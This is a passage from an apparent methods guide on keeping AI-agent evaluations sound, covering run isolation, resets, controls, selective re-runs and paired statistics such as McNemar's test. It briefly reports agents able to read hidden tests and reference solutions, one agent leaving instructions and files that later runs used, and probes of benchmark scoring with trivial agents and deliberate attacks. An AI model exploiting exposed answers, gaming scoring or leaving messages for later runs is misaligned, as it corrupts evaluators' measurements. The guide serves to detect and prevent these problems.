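The models' ranking also changed. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from a clean start but lost to it by 15.2 points from leftover work. Li and colleagues deliberately selected leftovers that looked finished but were wrong, so these figures don't predict the effect of accidental carry-over, which would sometimes include a correct solution, but they do give a sense of scale. If the example team's reset failed before one run in ten and lowered the score by 32 points each time, an arm that always went second would lose 3.2 points on average, which is more than the smallest gain the team cares about.

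### Final results and separate runs

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) gives two conditions a score must meet. *Outcome finality* means that no later event can change the result the score is meant to report. *Cross-unit separation* means that one run cannot change another run's starting conditions or outcome.

An evaluation can keep its runs separate without scoring each run's final state, or the reverse. Suppose an agent asks a service to change a record, and the service accepts the request but applies the change ten seconds later. If the scoring program waits ten seconds, it scores the final state, but if the next run uses the same service without a reset, it will start with the changed record. Giving each run its own copy of the service keeps the runs separate, but a program that scores the first run immediately may record a success as a failure.

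Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both problems by replaying fixed tool calls without a model, so that only the evaluation procedure could change the result. The calls went to a local service that applied a write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Five schedules with ten repetitions at each delay made 200 trials per procedure. The number of successful writes depended on when the program scored them:

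| Scoring procedure | 50 writes without delay | 150 writes with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Score as soon as the agent stops | 50 successes | 0 successes |
| Wait until the write has finished | 50 successes | 150 successes |
| Cancel pending writes, confirm, then score | 50 successes | 0 successes |

The same actions can therefore score 25% or 100%. Waiting and cancelling both give a final result, but they measure different things, so the team has to choose between them in advance. Scoring immediately can also favour one arm. If the memory tool takes ten seconds to save notes at the end of each run, any background job the agent started has ten more seconds to finish before the hidden tests begin. The arm with the tool would then score higher for a reason unrelated to memory.

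For the second condition, Casheekar and Tangirala replayed pairs of runs. The first run in each pair scheduled a write to a service. The second run set the service to its own starting value and succeeded if that value was still there at scoring. When both runs shared the service, the first run's write changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, at every delay above zero. In the other 50 pairs, the write arrived before the second run set its starting value, so the second run overwrote it.

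None of the 200 pairs showed the problem when each run stored its value under a separate key. A *verified reset* also reduced the count to zero. It waits for the first run's write to finish, restores the starting value, and checks it before the second run begins. The count was also zero when the first run wrote nothing, or when the order of the runs was swapped, which confirms that the delayed write caused the failures.

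The 75% doesn't measure how often real benchmarks have this problem, since three of the four delays were above zero by design. The useful result is that each second run began by setting the correct value, and the pending write then replaced it. A team that resets its database while old operations are still pending can have the same failure, even if the reset itself works correctly.

If the runs cannot be separated, the analysis can treat connected runs as one unit. In the replay, this grouped the 400 runs into 200 pairs but did not undo the 150 score changes. For the memory tool, notes that survive between rounds would connect the five attempts at a task, so the share of tasks solved five times out of five would no longer describe independent attempts. A developer who wants an agent to keep notes between sessions can legitimately study such a series of attempts, but has to repeat the whole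 series to measure the noise.

### What benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public papers and documentation of ten evaluations: WebArena, WorkArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench, τ-bench, ToolSandbox, TheAgentCompany, RE-Bench, Cybench and AgentCanary.

| Subject | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset between runs, or deliberate retention | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
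| Handling of unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence that runs are separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

OSWorld restores its virtual machine from a snapshot before each task, but its documents don't cover services outside the machine. RE-Bench lets agents run long computations in the background, and its documents don't cover what happens to these when time runs out. Leftover background work isn't a concern in τ-bench and ToolSandbox, because their tools are Python functions that change the simulated data before they return.

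One person coded the documents, and the ten evaluations were chosen deliberately, so the counts can't be generalized to other benchmarks. A benchmark may also have safeguards that its documents leave out. The constructed team's setup is closest to SWE-bench, which documents a time limit for the tests and a cleanup option. SWE-bench's documents don't cover whether every process the agent started has ended before grading, so the team would have to check this itself.

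Casheekar and Tangirala propose an *open-effects record* for such checks, a list of everything that may still matter when the agent stops. Each entry names the operation or resource, an identifier the team can use to look it up, its current status, and any way it could reach another run. For a background build, the entry would hold the process number and the status "pending" until the team has seen the process end. A transcript usually shows only that the agent started the build. An empty record is weak evidence that nothing remains, because the logging may have missed something. Casheekar and Tangirala relate that in the cyber evaluation behind AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left instructions and files that later runs found and used.

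### Reused containers and exposed answers

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested whether an agent works better with a long description of a scientific profession in its prompt. On 60 bioinformatics problems, with three runs per arm, the agent solved 46.7% with the description and 56.7% without it. The difference was −10.0 points (95% interval −16.7 to −3.3).

The cloud service could reuse a container for a later run, but the software cleared only the folder /workspace and left installed packages and the files in /tmp and /root in place. Agents had installed packages in 90 runs, so a later run could start with software that other runs had to install first. This could easily matter because each run was limited to 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens, and the agent hit one of those limits in 88 of 180 runs with the description and 61 of 180 without it.

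Kassis found no sign that an agent had read another run's results. But the logs don't show which container each run used, so we can't compare runs in new containers with runs in used ones, or tell which arm benefited from any carry-over. Carry-over probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because 19 of the 27 additional stops with the description came from the token limit. The agent resends the description on every turn, which uses up tokens directly.

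In *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), the starting state gave agents access to the answers. The benchmark tests coding agents over three sessions. To pass the third, an agent usually needs an arbitrary detail from an earlier one, such as the exact spelling of a marker that a reviewer asked for. An audit of the first set of runs found that agents could read files outside their task folder, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. The model that processed memories between sessions could also reach these files. Singh discarded the runs as evidence.

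The scores would not have revealed the fault. One memory method scored about 73% before the fix. After the fix, it scored 59% in an early table from isolated runs with a single seed, but passed 48 of 66 third sessions (73%) in the complete first version of the benchmark. An unchanged average after a fix doesn't show that the earlier runs were sound.

After the audit, Singh ran each agent in a container that held only the current task's files and gave each run its own area of the memory store. If the software could not set up this isolation, it recorded a failure instead of running the agent without it. Singh also planted a file outside the containers and confirmed that neither model could read it and that both could still do their work. The second check was necessary because a model that cannot run at all would also fail to read the file.

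### Preparing a clean re-run

To repeat the memory-tool comparison, the team builds a new container from the original image for every run and deletes it afterwards. This is safer than cleaning a used container, because nobody has to list what the agent may have changed. Outside services also need a clean state for each run. A database can start from a saved copy, and a hosted memory service needs a new user. Singh created a new user for every run in Mem0, a commercial memory service, because its notes would otherwise remain after the container was replaced.

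The team also empties the caches for replies, tool results and scores, and gives the runs new identifiers. The identifiers should be neutral, because Microsoft (2026) warns that user names and folder names can influence an agent. A working folder called "memory-tool-rerun" would give the treatment agent a hint about the experiment.

A re-run should use the same versions of the image, scaffold, packages and model, and the same processor and memory limits, because changing those limits changed the scores in Anthropic's tests. Singh could keep the agent program at one version but not the hosted model gpt-5.5, and therefore regards any live re-run as a new experiment, even with the same seeds.

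Before each run, the team compares the starting state with a *fingerprint* taken from a new container. The fingerprint contains hashes of the files, a list of installed packages, the running processes and open ports, the contents of the database, and the number of notes in the memory store. It leaves out items that always differ, such as timestamps. The fingerprints of the two arms should differ only by the memory tool, so comparing them would also reveal newer libraries in one arm's image. A fingerprint can detect changes only in the places it covers. In Kassis's setup, a fingerprint of /workspace alone would have matched before every run.

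The team can test the reset more directly by planting a marker. After scoring a run, it writes a long random string everywhere the agent could have written: the working folder, home folder, temporary folder, database and memory store. It confirms that its search program finds every copy, runs the reset, and searches again from the next run's environment. The team should also schedule one write to arrive a minute after the reset, to test for the failure that Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated.

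The string has to be random because ordinary text causes false alarms. Singh's scan of the results for traces of hidden material flagged phrases such as "1-based", which also occurred in text the agents were allowed to see.

One successful test is weak evidence that the reset works, because a reset that fails one time in twenty will still pass 95% of the time. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes 59 passes in a row. The team can automate the marker and check it after every run. For model A this gives about 2,000 checks, and if all of them pass, the failure rate is probably below 0.15%.

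Finally, the team reverses the order, so the arm that went first in each pair now goes second, and the pairs run from last to first. If going second gives a constant advantage, each arm gets it once per pair over the two experiments, and averaging the results cancels it. Tasks that originally ran late, when leftovers could have accumulated, now run early.

The original results already allow a rough check. If notes had survived between rounds, the tool's gain should have grown after the first attempt at each task. Assuming the attempts ran in order of round number, Model A gained 5.0 points in the first round and an average of 3.75 in the other four, so the gain didn't grow. But the difference between these figures has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the check can rule out only a carry-over effect larger than about 5 points.

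### Judging whether the re-run agrees

A re-run will almost never give the same number, so the team needs to know how large a difference is normal. Both estimates come from the same 200 tasks, and task-sampling noise therefore affects them equally and drops out of the comparison. Only run-to-run noise remains. With five rounds per arm, it gives each estimate a standard error of 1.34 points, and the difference between the estimates has the standard error

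√(1.34² + 1.34²) = 1.9 points.

In 95% of cases, two sound experiments will differ by less than 1.96 × 1.9 = 3.7 points. With 200 new tasks, task-sampling noise would count as well, and the range would be wider:

| First estimate | Compatible re-run, same tasks | Compatible re-run, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 points | 0.3 to 7.7 | −0.5 to 8.5 |
| 6.0 points | 2.3 to 9.7 | 1.5 to 10.5 |

Smaller experiments vary much more. The three rounds in Kassis's bioinformatics test gave differences of −11.7, −18.3 and 0.0 points with the same prompts and problems. If the run-to-run noise was similar to model A's, two single rounds on 60 problems could differ by 15 points by chance. Someone whose only re-run was the last round might have concluded that the first result was a mistake.

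Checking whether the re-run falls inside the first estimate's 95% interval is too strict because it ignores the noise in the re-run. On the same tasks, a sound re-run would fall outside that interval about 17% of the time. Comparing whether each result is significant is also misleading. If model A gained 4.0 points in the first experiment and 2.0 in the second, only the first gain would differ significantly from zero, but the two gains would still agree well because they would be only about one standard error apart.

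Agreement between the re-run and the first experiment is weak evidence that the first had no artefacts, since the re-run may repeat the same fault. Even a perfectly clean re-run with five rounds has an 80% chance of revealing an artefact only if it is at least 5.3 points. More rounds in the re-run would lower this threshold to 3.8 points at best, because the noise of the first experiment remains. For smaller artefacts, the team must rely on the fingerprint and the marker.

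If both experiments pass these checks, the team can pool the ten rounds, which reduces the standard error for these tasks to 0.95 points. If the first experiment had a fault that could have affected its scores, the team should discard the affected runs even if the re-run agrees with them. The written plan should include this rule too.

### Re-running only some of the results

A full re-run costs as much as the original experiment, so a team may want to repeat only the results that look wrong. This can introduce a bias larger than the effect under study. Suppose the memory tool does nothing, and the team repeats every failed treatment run once and keeps the second score. A task that the agent solves with probability *p* now counts as solved with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, so the treatment arm gains *p*(1 − *p*) on that task. The average gain over the tasks is *m*, the measure of run-to-run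 noise, which is 9 points for model A.

Repeating both runs of a pair doesn't solve the problem if the team uses the scores to choose which pairs to repeat. Suppose the tool is useless, and the team repeats only the pairs in which the baseline succeeded and the treatment failed. The treatment alone succeeds in 9% of all pairs, and the team keeps these results. The baseline alone succeeds in another 9%, and the team replaces these with new pairs that show no difference between the arms on average. The apparent gain is again 9 points.

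When the tool really works, repeating every discordant pair, whichever arm succeeded, has the opposite effect and shrinks the estimated gain. Suppose the tool raises the chance of success from 28% to 72% on 18 of the 200 tasks, for a true gain of 4 points across all 200. On those 18 tasks, the arms give different results in 60% of pairs. The team replaces these pairs with new ones, which show the true 44-point gain on average, but keeps the other 40% as ties. The estimated gain across all 200 tasks falls to 2.4 points.

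Re-running only the model with the largest estimated gain causes a similar error. If the tool helps three models by 4 points each, and the estimates are equally noisy, the largest estimate will be 5.1 points on average. Re-running that model will tend to give a result about a point lower, although nothing was wrong with the first result.

A partial re-run is sound if the team selects the runs by a fault it can identify without looking at the score, such as a mismatched fingerprint, then repeats every affected pair and uses the new scores whatever they are. A surprising score can still be a good reason to investigate. If the investigation finds an old server still running, the team should check all the runs for old servers, including those whose scores looked normal.

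The relaunched jobs in Kassis's experiment come close to this standard. A monitoring program stopped and restarted 19 hung jobs: 6 in the baseline arm, 7 in the arm with the full description, and 6 in a third arm with general scientific advice. The logs of the interrupted attempts are missing, so Kassis tested how much the restarts could affect the result. Counting all 19 jobs as failures left the difference at −10.0 points, and leaving out the first of the three rounds changed it to −9.2. In the separate tests with written questions, Kassis repeated requests that had failed for technical reasons but never repeated one because its answer was wrong.

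## Control comparisons with a known answer

Nobody knows the memory tool's true effect, so the team can't tell from a gain of 4 points whether its pipeline measured that effect correctly. To check the pipeline, the team can run other comparisons with roughly known answers through the same steps, from the container to the final calculation.

### The baseline against itself

If the team runs the unchanged agent in both arms, the true difference is zero. With one run per task in each arm, the measured difference has a standard error of √(0.18/200), or 3.0 points, so 95% of such differences should fall within about 5.9 points of zero. Model A's five baseline rounds form ten pairs, whose differences range from 1.0 to 5.5 points, all within that limit. With five rounds in each arm, the limit is 2.6 points.

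Those ten pairs test only the size of the noise, because all five rounds used the baseline's setup. To look for artefacts, the team needs a second baseline arm that matches the treatment arm (same container image, account, run identifiers and place in the queue) except that the memory tool is switched off. Any benefit from newer libraries in the treatment image, for example, would then appear in this arm too. The new arm adds 1,000 runs for model A, which the team should interleave with the runs of the other two arms.

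Such comparisons also test the calculation. Over many of them, about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. If a cache has filled each arm's five rounds with copies of one round, the true standard error is 3.0 points, but a formula for five separate runs gives 1.34, and about 38% of the comparisons will look significant. A rate near zero also suggests an error. If the team forgets to pair by task, it will use a standard error of 4.2 points instead of 1.34 and almost never find a significant difference, even when there is a real effect.

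*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) contains an accidental control of this kind. The paper describes a program that inspects a web application after a coding agent's first attempt fails and gives the agent its observations for a second attempt. Yang, Yang and Liu tested the program on Web-Bench, which has 50 web projects of 20 tasks each. The tasks build on one another, and a project ends when the agent fails the same task twice.

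With MiniMax M2.7 as the coding model, the configurations with and without WatchPoint were identical until the first attempt ended, and both ran at temperature 0. Yet the outcome of the first attempt differed on 113 of 980 tasks, and the first-attempt pass rate differed on 27 of 50 projects. With GLM-5 as the coding model, the outcome differed on 104 of 820 tasks, and the pass rate differed on 17 of 41 projects.

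These differences can safely be called noise only in the projects where Yang and colleagues had switched WatchPoint off, such as those built around a database, although they call all of them noise. Where WatchPoint was on, its feedback could turn a failure on task 3 into a pass and so give the agent a first attempt at task 4, which the other configuration never reached. Some of the later differences may therefore be effects of the treatment.

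In the projects with WatchPoint off, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 34.5% to 31.2% between the two MiniMax configurations, and one project went from 50% to 0%. In the projects with WatchPoint on, the share rose from 21.8% to 24.5%, a smaller change than the 3.3-point fall, which WatchPoint could not have caused. Yang and colleagues accept that variation alone can produce differences of about 6 points.

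They put more weight on the share of failed tasks that the agent repaired on its second attempt. With WatchPoint off, this share was nearly equal in the two configurations, as it should be, at 45.9% and 46.2%. With WatchPoint on, it was 57.6%, compared with 45.1% for the agent that saw only the test errors. This is better evidence, although the 57.6% comes from only 66 tasks and has a standard error of about 6 points.

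The control also casts doubt on another of the paper's comparisons. On the five projects chosen for a study with human testers, the WatchPoint configuration solved 47 tasks and the plain one solved 32. But nine of the 15 extra tasks came from the calculator and expression-editor projects, and the paper's list of projects shows that WatchPoint was switched off for both.

### How large an artefact could remain

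Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, changes how chat models behave elsewhere. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model turns down resources or powers that its task doesn't require. As a null test, Kaplan had 40 configurations answer every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases.

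Two false positives in 40 comparisons matches the expected 5%, though 40 comparisons can't establish the rate very precisely. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be a 22% chance of two or fewer false positives. The null test also left out a source of variation that affected some of the real comparisons. Kaplan measured several fine-tuned models on different server instances from their reference model, and the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between instances.

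When a comparison finds no difference, Kaplan reports an *equivalence bound*, the smallest symmetrical range around zero that contains the 90% interval. The interval is 90% because the claim requires two tests at the 5% level, one to show that the difference is not too high and one to show that it is not too low. Suppose the team in the constructed example compares the baseline with itself, using five rounds per arm, and finds a difference of 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −1.7 to 2.7. The bound is then 2.7 points, just below the 3-point gain the team cares about. If the difference were 1.0, the bound would be 3.2 points, and the team could not rule out an artefact as large as the effect it is looking for.

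Five rounds are too few for this purpose. Even if the setup has no artefact at all, the bound will come out below 3 points only 45% of the time. With ten rounds per arm the chance is 87%. The limit belongs in the written plan with the team's other rules. (Kaplan used 5 points as a reference and states that this was not fixed before the measurements.)

A bound applies only to the configuration that produced it. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful. When it reasoned before answering, its score on the resource questions stayed within 3 points of the reference, but with reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often.

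### Placebo treatments

Adding the memory tool does more than let the agent retrieve notes. The tool's description lengthens the prompt, its calls take extra steps, and writing a note makes the agent restate what it has found so far. A placebo tool keeps these side effects but removes the retrieval. For example, it could accept notes but answer every lookup with "no matching notes".

Suppose the placebo arm solves 53% of the tasks, between the baseline's 50% and the real tool's 54%. This would suggest that most of the gain comes from writing notes rather than reading them, and that a one-line instruction to summarise progress might do nearly as well. The remaining 1-point difference is smaller than its standard error of 1.3 points, so showing that reading helps would take a much larger experiment. The team should also count the tool calls in both arms, because an agent whose lookups always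 come back empty may stop using the tool, and the placebo would then no longer match the treatment.

Kaplan's study shows how much a result can depend on the placebo, which in this study is usually the same model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. These correct-advice models refused fewer harmful requests than the original models, by 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off. If Kaplan had compared the harmful fine-tunes with the original models instead, readers would have attributed to the harmful advice a drop in refusals that ordinary fine-tuning also causes. Both figures are exploratory and rest on only 35 questions.

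Placebo text can itself change a model's answers. Kaplan wanted to know whether reasoning hides the harmful training because of its content or merely because some text comes before the answer. Kaplan first replaced the reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto or one about the water cycle. After the Kyoto passage, most of the answers were about the trip, so Kaplan set that version aside.

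The second version used 256 tokens of either repeated dots or one repeated sentence, and the answers once again addressed the question. The model trained on 75% harmful advice fell short of the reference by 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler, and 5 with 256 tokens of its own reasoning. Filler seems to account for some of the effect, but it differed significantly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

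Luo and Peng (2026) also used a non-neutral sham in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*. They tested whether an agent's score rises because it comes across the answer during the evaluation. Three models answered 135 questions about Wikipedia articles, each through four interfaces such as search and memory. In one condition, they added a sentence with the correct answer to a source the agent could find. In the sham condition, the same sentence contained a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

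| Model | No added answer | Correct answer | Sham answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The correct answer beat the sham by 19.1 to 25.9 points, so the scores depend on what the added sentence states and not only on its presence. But the sham runs scored 7 to 8 points below the runs with no added answer. The wrong answers evidently misled the models, which accounts for part of the 19 to 26 points. Luo and Peng acknowledge that this contrast can't separate the benefit of the correct answer from the harm of the wrong one. The comparison with no added answer is more useful for estimating how much an exposed answer inflates a score, and it gives 11.3 to 18.0 points.

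The constructed team would have the same problem if its placebo returned notes from a different task. Those notes might lead the agent to open the wrong file, which would make the real tool look better than it is. An empty lookup is less likely to do harm.

### Changes that must show up

A pipeline that always reported zero difference would pass every comparison of the baseline with itself, so the team also needs a positive control, a change that is certain to help or harm.

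Suppose a team picks 20 of its 200 tasks, and the baseline solves half of those 20 on average. In one arm, the team replaces the agent's final patch on the 20 tasks with the reference solution. This raises the arm's score by 20 × 0.5/200, or 5 points. With five rounds per arm, the comparison should find a significant gain 97% of the time. The substituted runs also provide an exact check, because all 100 (20 tasks in each of five rounds) must count as solved. If only 80 do, either the hidden tests reject correct solutions or the software has attached some scores to the wrong runs.

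Substituting patches tests the scoring and the calculation, but not whether the agent can benefit from a memory. To test that, the team can put a correct hint, such as the name of the file that needs changing, into the memory store before the run. If the success rate doesn't rise, the agent may not be looking up its notes, or the tool may not be returning them. The team could then learn little about memory from a later comparison that found no benefit from the tool.

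The control should be about as large as the effect the team hopes to find. Kaplan's positive control was a model fine-tuned entirely on harmful advice. With reasoning on, it gave the desired answer on the resource questions 12 points less often than the reference (95% interval 8 to 17), a change the test could clearly detect. But in the same configuration, models trained on up to 75% harmful advice showed no detectable change, while 90% produced a drop of about 9 points. Someone who had tried only the fully harmful version would have trusted the test too much. In the constructed example, substituting 12 patches instead of 20 would give a gain of 3 points, which five rounds per arm would detect only about 62% of the time.

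### Agents that do nothing useful

Control agents can also test the benchmark itself. A do-nothing agent ends each run without changing anything, and its score shows how many points a real agent could get without doing the work. In a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues reported that such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench. Some of the simulated customers make requests that company policy forbids, and the correct result for those requests is an unchanged database, which is what a do-nothing agent leaves. The 38% describes the original τ-bench, so a team that uses its successor, τ²-bench, should run its own do-nothing agent.

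Comparing two arms may not remove this problem. A safeguard that makes an agent refuse more requests, for good reasons or bad ones, would raise the agent's score on tasks where doing nothing is correct.

In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran three trivial agents on every task of their benchmark, which asks agents to configure applications to run in containers. The do-nothing agent submits the files it was given. The transcriber mechanically copies the task's specification into configuration files without opening the application's source code. The stub submits a minimal server that answers on the right port and does little else.

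| Submission | Tasks solved | Mean partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0% | 0.22 |
| Transcriber | 0% | 0.34 |
| Stub | 0% | 0.44 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 52.9% | 0.72 |
| Highest-scoring model | 75.0% | 0.86 |
| Reference solution | 100% | 1.00 |

The partial score gives credit for stages such as a successful build, so an agent can score above zero without doing anything. The do-nothing agent gets 0.42 on tasks that begin with a broken configuration and almost nothing on tasks that begin without one. If a treatment makes an agent give up early, the partial score will therefore understate the harm on the first group.

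The transcriber solved the pilot tasks outright. Ding and colleagues found that the early specifications contained 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks looked for, so they threw out the pilot results and rewrote the specifications. In a paired comparison on those tasks, a prompt that made an agent copy from the specification more diligently would have appeared to improve its engineering skill.

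The benchmark admits a task only if all three trivial agents fail it, so the zeros in the table confirm that the filter worked but can't reveal a shortcut that none of these agents tries. Ding and colleagues also tried three deliberate attacks on the scoring, and none solved any of the 135 tasks they covered. They paired each attack with a deliberately weakened check to test whether it exploited the intended weakness. Without that step, a broken attack would have made the scoring look secure.

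For the memory-tool benchmark, the do-nothing agent submits an empty patch, so it should fail all 200 tasks. If it passes a task, that task's hidden tests already succeed on the original code, and the team should repair or remove the task in both arms.

### Checks that cannot fail

Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, lost a complete experiment to a faulty check. The paper is about mathematical models of memory, but the fault could occur in any experiment that uses seeds. Lee wanted to repeat a result on 16 randomly generated systems, numbered 16 to 31, that no earlier run had used. The software had a check for reused seeds and a test of whether that check could raise an alarm.

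That test worked only for the numbers 0 to 15, which the first study had reserved. For 16 to 31, the check could not show the failure it was supposed to detect. Under a rule Lee had fixed in advance, this made all 32 parts of the experiment invalid, and the software discarded their results without saving them. Lee corrected the check, tested it on systems from earlier studies and decided not to try again if the second attempt was also invalid. The rerun passed every check. The seeds had been fresh all along, but without the rule, Lee would have had a pass from a check that stale seeds would also have passed.

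A check also cannot fail if it only restates arithmetic. Lee found that several of the first study's preregistered criteria were identities, true in the model whatever the experiment finds, and reports them as such. The constructed team would also be checking an identity if it "verified" that the gain equals the number of tasks only the treatment solved minus the number only the baseline solved, with the difference divided by 200. In a single round, this is true of any data, including copied runs.

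Waiting for the average to settle has a similar weakness. For the memory tool, the *k*th round typically moves the running average of the gain by 3.0/√(*k*(*k* − 1)) points, which is 2.1 at the second round, 0.7 at the fifth and 0.15 at the twentieth. The average settles because each new round has less weight, so it would also settle if the gain were an artefact. Lee constructed a mathematical case in which an average was still 1.6 units from its limit after 1,000 steps, although doubling the number of steps moved it by only 0.08.

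The remedy is to plant a fault and see whether the check finds it:

| Check | Planted fault | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for copied runs | Copy a transcript into another round and change its timestamps | The search reports the pair |
| Fingerprint of the starting state | Install one extra package in a container | The run does not start |
| Failure log | Kill a container halfway through a run | The log records an infrastructure failure, not an unsolved task |
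| Hidden tests | Submit an empty patch for every task | All 200 fail |
| Calculation | Swap the labels of the two arms | The gain changes from 4.0 to −4.0 points |

The team should plant the faults under the same conditions as the real experiment. A search for copied runs that works on model A's transcripts may miss copies in model B's if model B's provider formats replies differently, just as Lee's check worked for one range of numbers but failed for the next. The team should label each planted run so that it can be excluded from the final analysis, and confirm that the analysis program excludes it.

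## Estimating and testing the effect for one model

With the runs checked, the team can start its analysis with a single round on a single model. In round 3, model A solved 100 of the 200 tasks without the memory tool and 112 with it. Matching the two runs of each task gives four counts:

| | Baseline solves the task | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment solves the task | 86 | 26 |
| Treatment fails | 14 | 74 |

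The arms have different outcomes on 40 tasks, called discordant pairs. The treatment arm succeeds on 26 of these and the control arm on the other 14, so the estimated gain is (26 − 14)/200, or 6 percentage points.

### The paired standard error

To find the standard error, the team gives each task a value *x*: 1 if only the treatment arm solved it, −1 if only the baseline did, and 0 if the arms agree. The average of *x* is the gain, 0.06. The variance of *x* is the average of its squares minus the square of its average:

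(26 + 14)/200 − 0.06² = 0.196

With 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.196/200), or 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 12.1 points.

If the team ignored the pairing and treated the arms as two separate samples of tasks, it would add the variances of the two scores:

√(0.56 × 0.44/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) = 5.0 points

The interval would then run from −3.8 to 15.8. It is too wide because both arms attempted the same tasks.

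These formulas are old, but their common use in language-model evaluation goes back to Miller, who adapted them from other sciences. For example, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, adopt both versions for inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations. The unpaired version is still useful when two teams publish only their scores and standard errors. Miller recommends publishing the correlation *r* between the two sets of task scores as well, because a reader can then recover the paired standard error:

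SE² = SE₁² + SE₀² − 2 *r* SE₁ SE₀

In round 3 the arms' scores have standard errors of about 3.5 points each and a correlation of 0.60, which again gives 3.1.

### What McNemar's test asks

McNemar's test (1947) is used to check whether the discordant pairs, the only ones it counts, favour one arm more than chance would explain. If the memory tool made no difference, each of the 40 discordant tasks would be equally likely to favour either arm, like a coin toss. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Forty coin tosses split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time, so p is about 0.08, and the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

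The 160 tasks on which the arms agree don't affect this p-value. If the team deleted them, the gain would rise from 6 points (12/200) to 30 (12/40), but p would stay at 0.08. The team therefore still needs the estimate and its interval to judge how much the tool helps.

The 8% comes from the exact version of the test, which adds up binomial probabilities. McNemar's original version uses a normal approximation with the statistic (26 − 14)²/(26 + 14) = 3.6 and gives p = 0.058. A one-sided exact test, which counts only splits in favour of the tool, gives p = 0.040. All three versions are legitimate, but a team could make this result significant by choosing the one-sided test after seeing the table, so the choice belongs in the written plan.

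Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, had good reason to use the one-sided version because they wanted to know whether compressing a model had damaged it. They compared compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B with the original on 25,282 questions. Reducing the model's stored intermediate calculations to 8 bits turned 1,241 right answers wrong and 1,042 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but p was 0.00002. Another 8-bit version changed almost as many results, 1,095 for the worse and 1,106 for the better, and showed no sign of damage. Counting the changed results without their direction would have made the two versions look about equally risky.

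How much the number of discordant pairs matters is easiest to see on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues. Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents*, ran three scaffolds once per task with each of two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of their comparisons were:

| First agent | Second agent | Only first solves | Only second solves | Difference | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
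| SWE-agent, Flash | OpenHands, Flash | 25 | 4 | 7.0 points | 0.0001 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Pro | OpenHands, Pro | 22 | 10 | 4.0 points | 0.050 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Flash | OpenHands, Flash | 23 | 11 | 4.0 points | 0.058 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Pro | mini-SWE-agent, Flash | 13 | 13 | 0.0 points | 1.0 |

In the two middle rows the first agent leads by 12 tasks, exactly as the memory tool does in round 3. The p-value is 0.050 with 32 discordant pairs, 0.058 with 34 and 0.081 with the memory tool's 40. A lead of 12 is less surprising when more tasks could have gone either way. (These p-values don't allow for the number of comparisons, which the next section takes up.)

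A 13–13 split gives the highest possible p-value but doesn't show that the two models are equally good. Bin and colleagues report an interval from −3.3 to 3.3 points for the difference between the models, so either one could be 3 points better.

The exact test and the paired interval can also disagree. For the 23–11 split, the paired interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero, but the exact p-value is above 0.05. The exact test is slightly too conservative because the number of wins must be a whole number, and the paired interval, which uses a normal approximation, is slightly too narrow. If the conclusion depends on the method, the team should report the result as borderline.

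### The pooling error

It is wrong to pool Model A's five rounds into one table of 1,000 pairs. Kübler and colleagues explain why with an extreme case. Suppose every round is a copy of round 3. The pooled table then has 130 pairs that only the treatment solved and 70 that only the baseline solved. McNemar's test treats these as 200 independent coin tosses and gives p = 0.00003. More copies can make p arbitrarily small, even though they add no information.

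The pooled interval is just as misleading. Its standard error is √(0.196/1000), or 1.4 points, so it runs from 3.3 to 8.7 points. Because the lower end exceeds 3 points, the team would ship the memory tool under its own rule based on one round, even though the correct interval for that round includes zero.

The solution is to average the runs within each task before analysing the tasks. Each task then contributes one number, its success rate over five treatment runs minus its success rate over five baseline runs. To get the standard error of the mean difference, the team divides the variance of these 200 numbers by 200 and takes the square root, as with one run per task.

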